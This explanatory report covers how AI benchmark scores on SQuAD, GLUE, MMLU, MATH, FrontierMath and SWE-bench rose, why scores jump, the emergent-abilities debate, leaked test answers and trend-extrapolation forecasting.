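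When machines passed people on SQuAD depends on which human score is the baseline. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives later human scores of 91.2% for F1 and 82.3% for exact matches. *NewsQA* reports a human F1 of 80.7%, measured in a different way, and machines were only three points below that in November 2016. Most human "errors" on SQuAD were disagreements about whether to include an inessential word, so a system could pass people partly by learning the annotators' habits.

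Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced GLUE, a benchmark that averaged scores on nine existing language tasks. They reported a launch score of 70.0 in April 2018 and judged that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". Their best system used ELMo, an early form of pretraining, and scored 4.4 points higher than the same system without it. This gain was a better clue to later progress than the overall score, because it came from a technique that people had only begun to develop.

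Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, report that OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on GLUE and BERT scored 80.2. By early July 2019 the state of the art was 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1. The 2018 judgement was accurate for that year's models but out of date 15 months later. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models, more computing power, more data and better use of the words on both sides of a given word.

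GLUE's average score hid slower progress on its diagnostic set, a group of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test points such as double negation. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 1, the best system at launch scored 0.28 and people scored 0.80. When the average score passed the human baseline in 2019, the best diagnostic score was only 0.42, and models were still at or below chance on some kinds of sentence.

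SuperGLUE's designers made it a harder replacement for GLUE by keeping two of GLUE's hardest tasks and rejecting new ones that a BERT-based system already did well. The launch score was 71.5, against a human baseline of 89.8. Google's T5 reached 88.9 within five months, and a Microsoft system passed the baseline in January 2021 with 90.3. The designers had expected the last few points on the two tasks from GLUE to be difficult. Closing the overall gap with the human baseline took 20 months, not much longer than it had for GLUE.

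### MMLU

Because models had beaten these benchmarks so quickly, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues created a much broader test, MMLU, which they introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, collected from practice exams and other online sources, cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

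The three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. A forecaster who had seen only the three smaller models' scores would have found no sign of progress. Scores on SuperGLUE had also risen with model size, but more gradually, and the small versions were already above chance on that benchmark.

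Smaller models could also score above chance if they were trained differently. The launch score of 48.9% belonged to UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter network that its developers had trained on other question-answering datasets. Even its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%. The apparent threshold somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters was therefore specific to GPT-3 and its training, and did not show that the questions required a model that large.

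MMLU had two human baselines. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already beaten when the benchmark launched. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the 95th percentile of people who take the real exams and on educated guesses where they lacked figures.

Scores rose fairly steadily towards the expert estimate. DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022, and *Language models surprised us* (Cotra, 2023) gives 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023. After correction for guessing, the four scores from launch onwards are 32%, 57%, 82% and 87%. Before that correction, scores rose about 19 points in the 18 months up to Chinchilla, and about 19 more in the 12 months up to GPT-4. General improvements in language models produced most of this progress, and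 forecasters still expected it to be slower.

### MATH: the launch paper

MATH looked at first like the exception to this pattern. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and reserved 5,000 of them for testing (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). A system has to produce the final answer itself, so guessing scores almost nothing.

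The models the team tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 that the team had trained on a large set of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% after seeing eight solved problems.

Six university students each tried 20 of the problems, with an hour to finish and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and one who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. These samples are small, so the 40% score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

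Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to score 40%. GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and a version 15 times larger scored 6.9%. They assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which means each tenfold increase adds about 1.3 percentage points. Reaching 40% would then take roughly 26 tenfold increases from the larger model, or about 10^35 parameters, which they called impractical.

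The estimate depended on the choice of scale as well as on two scores only 1.5 points apart. If log-odds rise in a straight line instead, the same two scores give about 10^19 parameters. That is smaller than the first estimate by a factor of 10^16, but still far beyond any model anyone could build. Neither calculation predicted when a system would score 40%. The team wrote that new algorithms would be necessary, and offered its result as a reason to look for them.

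Two experiments in the paper were relevant to later progress. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on the mathematics exercises, scored 5.4%, slightly better than the 5.2% of a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not been trained on them. Mathematical text was evidently an efficient substitute for size. When the best model wrote out a full solution before its answer, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. The team suspected that early mistakes derailed the later steps, and expected the method to help once models made fewer mistakes.

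### MATH: what Minerva changed

The best published score stayed at 6.9% for the next 15 months. Then, at the end of June 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported 50.3% for Google's Minerva, more than seven times the previous record and far above what forecasters had predicted.

Part of the jump came from published scores being well behind the models in use. The Minerva team tested a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had previously published a score for it on the full test.

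Minerva started from PaLM, a Google language model that came in three sizes. Its developers continued training each size on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They took care to keep the formulas, which ordinary cleaning of web text often removes. In testing, the model was given four problems with worked solutions and then wrote out its own solution step by step. The developers also tried majority voting, in which the model solves the same problem many times and the most common final answer counts.

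| Parameters | PaLM (%) | Minerva, one solution (%) | Minerva, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

For the largest model, the mathematical training added 24.8 points and majority voting another 16.7. In log-odds, the gains were 1.66 and 0.69. Minerva with 8 billion parameters, giving one solution per problem, beat PaLM with 540 billion, so the mathematical training helped more than making the model over 60 times larger. The launch paper's experiment found the same thing, but with a much smaller effect.

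Majority voting works because a problem usually has one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so correct solutions agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do. Minerva generated 64 solutions per problem with its largest model and 256 with the others. Voting required no further training, and it raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score from 27.6% to 43.4%.

The effect of model size is harder to measure because the larger models had less mathematical training. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added only about 6 points, or 7 with voting, but the largest model was trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical data, compared with 109 billion for the middle model and 164 billion for the smallest. With equal training, the largest model would probably have had a bigger lead.

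All three versions of Minerva wrote step-by-step solutions on MATH, so Lewkowycz and colleagues did not measure how much this method contributed. Indirect evidence suggests that it did little on its own. PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 8.8%, not much above the 6.9% of a GPT-2 model that gave only final answers. Writing out steps probably became useful when mathematical training made each step more reliable, as Hendrycks and colleagues had expected. Majority voting also depends on writing out steps, since the votes come from separate attempts at a full solution.

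The model that scored 43.4% had 62 billion parameters, whereas the launch paper's trend implied that a score of 40% would take 10^35. The trend described fairly well what happens when researchers make the same kind of model bigger, but it was of little use for predicting a score that also depended on training data and on how people used the model.

Leaked answers do not seem to explain the result. A search of the mathematical web pages used to train the 62-billion-parameter model found none of the 100 problems it had answered correctly with the most confidence. Rewording 20 problems or changing their numbers did not consistently lower its accuracy. About 8% of its correct solutions relied on faulty reasoning, as did about 30% at the highest difficulty level. Minerva's gains also carried over to a new set of 272 undergraduate science problems, where the largest model's score rose from 7.1%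 to 30.8%.

Minerva had outscored only the weakest of the six students. By the middle of 2023, the best score on MATH was about 70%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1, an early reasoning model (a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering). That was above the Olympiad medallist's 90%, and so close to 100% that MATH could no longer separate the best systems.

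In log-odds, the score rose by 2.6 over the 15 months to Minerva, by 0.8 over the following year and by 2.1 over the 14 months to o1. Progress was uneven even on this scale, and both fast periods came with new ways of training or using a model. The test may also have been easier than it first looked. Matthew Barnett, who had looked through the problems, commented on Cotra's article that many needed only routine calculation and that the time limit might explain the students' low scores.

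### Gaps and delays

| Benchmark | Launch score | Human baseline | First known score above it | Months from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | 70.0 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 15 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 20 |
| SQuAD, F1 (2016) | 51.0% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 27 |
| MMLU (2020) | 48.9% | 89.8% (experts) | 90.0% | 39 |
| MATH (2021) | 6.9% | 90% (best student) | 94.8% | 42 |

In these five cases, systems generally took longer to reach the human baseline when they started further below it, but the waits varied much less than the initial gaps. Systems started 83 points below the baseline on MATH and 17 points below on GLUE, but MATH took less than three times as long. The two remaining tests fit this pattern badly. On the Winograd challenge, systems started about 45 points below people, and the best one was still slightly behind nine years later. On LAMBADA, they started almost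 90 points below, and GPT-3 had closed most of that gap in four years.

These five cases are a small, non-random sample. People remember these tests partly because machines beat them, and some scores, such as those on GLUE's diagnostic set, rose more slowly. A forecaster could reasonably have used the launch gap to guess which test would take longest to beat, but not how scores would change in the meantime.

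As with images, the biggest gains came from models first trained on other data. R-CNN ended the plateau on PASCAL VOC with a network trained on ImageNet, and pretrained language models did the same on the Winograd challenge and GLUE. Language benchmark creators also tended to describe the limits of then-current methods as properties of the task, as Karpathy had with CIFAR-10, although the MATH paper noted that new methods could change its conclusion.

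The first scores on SQuAD, GLUE and LAMBADA came from baselines built by the benchmarks' makers, sometimes without much tuning, whereas ImageNet's first results were the best of 11 competing teams. Part of the early rise on the language benchmarks came from other researchers trying them for the first time, which is why SQuAD scores could gain 19 points in four months.

How people use a trained model also affects scores more in language than in image recognition. An ImageNet network takes a photograph and returns its guesses, so there is little to adjust after training. GPT-3 gained ten points on LAMBADA when its input included a few examples, and Minerva gained almost 17 on MATH by taking a majority vote among its sampled answers. A low score on a language benchmark can therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that nobody has yet found a good way to get the model to use it,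 and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

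## Why do scores jump, and when is a jump a real gain?

Google's Minerva raised the best published MATH score sevenfold in a single paper, and scores on ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and the Winograd challenge have also jumped. Four things can cause a jump. The scoring rule may give no credit until a system gets almost everything right. Users may find a better way to run an existing model. Researchers may invent a new training method. The score may also be misleading, because answers leaked into the training data or the grading was faulty. These causes differ in how much warning forecasters get and in whether the new system can do more than the old one.

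### Twenty steps, one mark

Many benchmarks give a single score for a task that takes many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake makes the result wrong, and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the task right with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 100 steps | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 12.2% |
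| 95% | 5 | 35.8% |
| 98% | 2 | 66.8% |

If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, cutting errors from 20 to 10 per hundred steps adds 11 points to the score, and cutting them from 10 to 2 adds another 55. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), the same kind of jump occurs whenever a skill combines several others that improve smoothly, because their success rates multiply.

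When a task counts as solved only if all 20 of its steps are right, a low score can hide a lot of skill. A system that gets four steps in five right finishes about one task in 87, so it has a 31% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks. A system that gets only three steps in five right would almost certainly score zero, so both could get the same score despite their difference in skill.

The rise from 1% to 67% is a real gain for anyone who needs the whole task done, since getting 17 of 20 steps right is of little use to them. But the rise comes from steady progress in accuracy per step, and someone measuring that could have predicted it.

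### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Google researchers, calls an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it. As training compute grows, scores on tests of such an ability stay at the level of guessing, then jump well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

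"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a set of arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, until it had 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, on which the three smaller GPT-3 models all scored about the same.

Their most instructive case for a forecaster is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers thought the network's design or its training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, although the 62-billion-parameter version had not.

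Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these jumps to the scoring rule. They started from the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens the model has to predict, where p is the probability it gives the correct token. If the loss is (N/c)^α for a model with N parameters, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, the model predicts a single token correctly with probability exp(−(N/c)^α). An answer of L tokens counts as correct only if every token is right, so accuracy is roughly that probability to the power L. This is the 20-step calculation with tokens in place of steps. If a researcher instead counts the wrong tokens, the expected count is L times the chance of an error on one token, which falls smoothly as the model grows.

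"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether jumps depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell gradually as the models grew. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance.

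Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the jumps other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two of its 39 scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other, multiple choice, gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. A model can therefore assign steadily more probability to the right option and still score zero until that option overtakes the rest. When the team scored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score instead, its jumps disappeared.

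The arithmetic evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only four sizes of GPT-3. The largest was 26 times bigger than the next, so nobody could see how scores changed between those two. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that their approximation treats errors on different tokens as independent when they are not, though it matched the results well.

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people want exact answers for many tasks. A user who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, he argued, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In the 2022 paper, loss on six BIG-Bench tasks had improved in small models while their scores stayed flat, but this had not helped his team predict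 where the scores would rise. On a task of converting phonetic spelling, even the loss had a sharp bend. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when.

Wei's condition is the right one for forecasting. A smooth curve found after the jump shows that the model's underlying improvement may have been gradual, but a forecaster needs the curve before the jump.

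### Can smoother signals give warning?

The scoring rule explains many jumps, probably including the arithmetic ones, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability a model assigned to the right answer, and again using the Brier score. By either measure, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

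In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used models that still score at chance to predict when an ability will appear. Fine-tuning a small model on examples of a task made the ability appear earlier in general training, and more examples made it appear earlier still. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate how low the loss had to be for a model to start succeeding without fine-tuning. On all four benchmarks they tried, the estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss.

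In the best cases, this gave warning of a jump in models with up to four times the training compute of the models used. That is a short lead, since PaLM's two larger versions differed in training compute by a factor of about ten. It was also a backtest on tasks that bigger models had already learned, so the team knew the jump existed.

Scores can be forecast much further ahead once models solve at least some of the tasks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtested forecasts on one benchmark and found them useful as long as the models used for fitting had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable.

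Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted models' scores on some tasks from their scores on other benchmarks. Across 77 public models, a single general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores on standard tests. They fitted S-shaped curves linking three such factors to four tasks from the emergent-abilities list, generally using the 47 models with the least training compute. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well, even though the models used to fit them often scored only slightly above chance. The team published the curves in May 2024, and by September the curves had also held for newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

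This is good evidence that jumps on individual tasks follow general ability closely. But the method predicts the stronger model's score on one benchmark from its scores on several others, so forecasting a model that nobody has trained also requires predicting the general factors. Within a single family of models, these factors rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Luck also plays a part in jumps, because training starts from random numbers and researchers usually train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned the general rule and one that had not. As size grew, the share of successful models rose gradually,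 while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

Language models trained the same way can also succeed or fail depending on their random starting point. Researchers reset the last layer of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 random ways, then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached 25% or more. All 80 copies of a model three times larger scored at about chance or better. A published jump between two model sizes may therefore partly reflect which runs happened to succeed.

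A model can gain an ability abruptly during a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five small model sizes. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared when the model learned which earlier words to draw on. When the team copied that pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

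Signs like this can give advance notice. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that has to form before a model can continue repeated patterns. The moment it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would gain the ability, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. The component alone could give false alarms. In an artificial language designed to make this signal fail, it also formed in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. Adding a second condition removed the false alarms. However, the models were tiny, researchers already understood how the skill worked, and nobody has yet given comparable warning of a jump in a leading model.

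Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others were noisy, stayed flat, jumped, or got worse for a time. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a more encouraging result from 2025, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. Developers can use this to compare models at a loss somebody has already reached, but not to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss nobody has reached yet.

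### Getting more out of the same model

A better way of using a trained model can raise its scores without changing the model, as majority voting did for Minerva. Such gains are hard to predict before someone tries the technique.

Letting a system check its work is especially helpful on long tasks. Suppose a system that gets 80% of steps right can test each step and try again once if it fails. If the check is reliable and the second attempt is as good as the first, it gets 96% of steps right, and its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from 1% to 44%. Programming suits this approach because a system can run its code and see whether it works.

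A technique may also look useless when researchers first try it. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning on maths word problems beat asking for the answer directly only when the model had about 68 billion parameters. Fine-tuning to follow instructions worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at about 100 billion. A forecaster who had tested these techniques only on small models would have dismissed both.

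Once somebody has tried a technique, though, its later gains may be predictable. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to models' results on grade-school maths problems with and without written-out reasoning. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the results of stronger ones, whether or not the answer was chosen by a vote among five solutions. The benefit of written-out reasoning grew more with model strength than the benefit of voting did.

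Jumps of this kind are real gains for anyone who can use the model in the same way and afford the extra computing. But comparisons over time are misleading if the method changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says the research group significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. The scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its attempts, so some of the difference between scores from before and after the upgrade may come from it.

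### A new method: reasoning models

The reasoning models of late 2024 combined better use of a model with a new way of training it. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that leads to right answers. The model learns to write long chains of reasoning, notice mistakes and try another approach, so an early error in a task with many steps is less likely to make the final answer wrong.

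The scores in OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 separate the effect of the new model from the effect of sampling. They come from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. A vote among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring program raised it to 93%. In log-odds, the new model added 3.0 and sampling added another 1.5.

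A trend fitted to earlier models would have missed this gain, just as a trend fitted to the ImageNet scores of 2010 and 2011 would have missed AlexNet's. But Minerva's voting had shown in 2022 that models do better on maths when they use more computing on each problem, so it was reasonable to expect that training a model to use the extra computing well would help more. After the jump, progress became regular again. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on the examination rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time on each problem, and Epoch AI later found faster trends for reasoning models than for earlier ones.

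When other developers get the same gain from the same method, the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one company's testing. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and explained how it had trained the model. R1 scored about 80% on the same examination.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the most widely reported test of AI programming. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass, including some that fail without the fix. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as the Verified set.

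In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

OpenAI engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task was to make a program read type hints, but its tests also required a function called get_annotation, which was not in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the bug report.

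These percentages come to about 82 of the 500 problems. A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. The slow rise in top scores was therefore poor evidence that AI was improving more slowly at programming.

Leaked answers inflate scores. The bug reports and their fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for leaked material. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and fix when given only an identification number.

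OpenAI first noticed the leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those problems make up 6.2% of the test, about as much as the record had risen in six months. This doesn't show that leakage caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. Questioning the models showed that they had seen some of the answers, but it didn't measure how many points this added. Still, a forecaster could no longer tell from the 2025 scores whether models were improving or remembering answers.

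The best check is a new test of the same kind, like the photographs that Recht and colleagues collected for ImageNet. A gain in skill will mostly carry over to the new problems, unlike a gain from leaked answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems. OpenAI found some leakage there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Did high scores carry over to real work?

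In mathematics, new results soon followed high scores. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, original problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch released that tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

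A month later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version that a computer can check. In December, Radar Digital (2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that Google DeepMind had proved part of a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

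A high FrontierMath score did not guarantee any of this. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, whereas an open conjecture needs a full proof, and every known technique may have already failed on it. But this sequence is strong evidence that the rise in scores reflected real mathematical ability, because the proofs did not exist beforehand and so could not have been leaked.

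The evidence from software is less favourable. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

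| Output per developer | With all three kinds of tool (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps had appeared since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

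The team's explanation is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release, and that these stages limit the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with that elasticity and two equally important stages, one done by AI and one by people, unlimited AI output would raise final output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

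The study is observational, so developers who adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed, although the researchers found no sign of diverging trends before adoption. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and measures quality only indirectly. The agents were newer and less widely used than autocomplete, and all of them predate the models of autumn 2026.

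*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for an earlier period. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, the study also found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers gained.

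The two fields are not directly comparable because a famous proof shows the best model's best attempt, while the GitHub figures are averages over ordinary use. A computer can also check a finished proof within hours, whereas a code change still has to pass human review and then find users. SWE-bench Verified tested only whether a system could write a change that passed the tests, which is close to the stage where Demirer and colleagues found large gains. Forecasting software releases from such a score would also require predicting how quickly review and release will change.

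## How well does extending a past trend predict later scores?

Extending a trend is the simplest way to forecast benchmark scores, because a forecaster can do it with only past scores and their dates, without knowing why systems are improving. On ImageNet, this worked fairly well once researchers had settled on convolutional networks, but forecasts based on the two results before that were far off. Several teams have since refined the technique and tested their versions on scores left out of the fitting. The best versions are typically off by 8 to 10 percentage points when forecasting a few months ahead. Their forecasts tend to be too low when a new kind of system arrives between the last score used and the date being forecast.

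### One benchmark and two scales

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to a benchmark's past scores and read off its value at a later date. On a percentage scale, the line eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. Forecasters usually avoid this by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0% and 100%. Its formula is 1/(1 + e^−(at + b)), where t is the date and the forecaster chooses a and b to fit the scores. This is much the same as fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the scores and converting the result back to a percentage.

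Epoch AI's FrontierMath is useful for comparing the two scales because scores on its first three tiers went from almost nothing to near the maximum in less than two years. The best models solved about 2% of these problems at the end of 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A forecaster could have used just those two scores to predict the score for September 2026, nine months later.

On the percentage scale, the score had risen by 38.7 points in a year. Adding three quarters of that, or 29 points, gives a forecast of about 70%. In log-odds, the score had risen by 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38. Adding three quarters of that, or 2.64, gives 2.26, which is about 91%. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

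The log-odds forecast looks excellent, but its accuracy depends on whether the earlier and later scores are comparable. Epoch revised FrontierMath's hardest tier during 2026, and any similar changes to the first three tiers would have affected the later scores. Such changes are unlikely to reverse the result, since the 94% score would have to be about 14 points too high for the straight-line forecast to be closer.

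The score for the end of 2024 is a bigger problem because there are two candidates. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% in a test OpenAI ran itself, using a great deal of computing power. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it on a larger set of problems.

| Starting score | Straight-line forecast for September 2026 | Log-odds forecast for September 2026 |
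|---|---|---|
| 2%, end of 2024 | 70% | 91% |
| 10%, April 2025 | 73% | 82% |
| 25%, end of 2024 | 52% | 54% |

All six forecasts pass through 40.7% at the end of 2025, and all are below the reported 94%. Raising the starting score from 2% to 25% lowers the log-odds forecast by 37 points. Switching between the two scales has a smaller effect, and matters little when the scores are in the middle of the range.

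The forecasts differ because the line that starts at 2% includes o3's jump to 25%, and the line that starts at 25% leaves it out. The jump was a gain of 2.79 in log-odds, 79% of the whole rise from 2% to 40.7%. The first line spreads the jump over 2025, so extending it in effect assumes that another of similar size will follow, while extending the second assumes that such jumps are over. The scores alone are not enough to tell which assumption is right. In the first nine months of 2026 the log-odds rose by another 3.1, nearly six times the pace of the line from 25%.

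The 91% forecast was therefore good partly because another burst of progress followed. A careful forecaster at the end of 2025 might well have rejected it, because the best reported score a year earlier was about 25%. It would have been safer to run the calculation from several starting points and treat the spread, here 52% to 91%, as the minimum uncertainty. Even that range was too low, though its bottom was well above the 32% that Todd had expected for the end of 2026.

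### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks go from very hard to nearly solved in a year or two, so a single benchmark rarely gives a forecaster more than a handful of record scores. Epoch therefore joins many benchmarks into one long series using item response theory, a method examiners use to compare candidates who sat different exams. In its usual form, the method estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from which candidates got which questions right.

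Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were a single question. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fit the S-shaped formula described earlier to these scores as closely as possible by adjusting the capability of each model and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares a benchmark with a third model. The units are arbitrary, so the team fixed them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

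Although this calculation doesn't use release dates, the capabilities of record-setting models rose in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A 0.55-unit gain is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecaster can extend this line and then convert the predicted capability into a score on any benchmark whose difficulty and slope are known.

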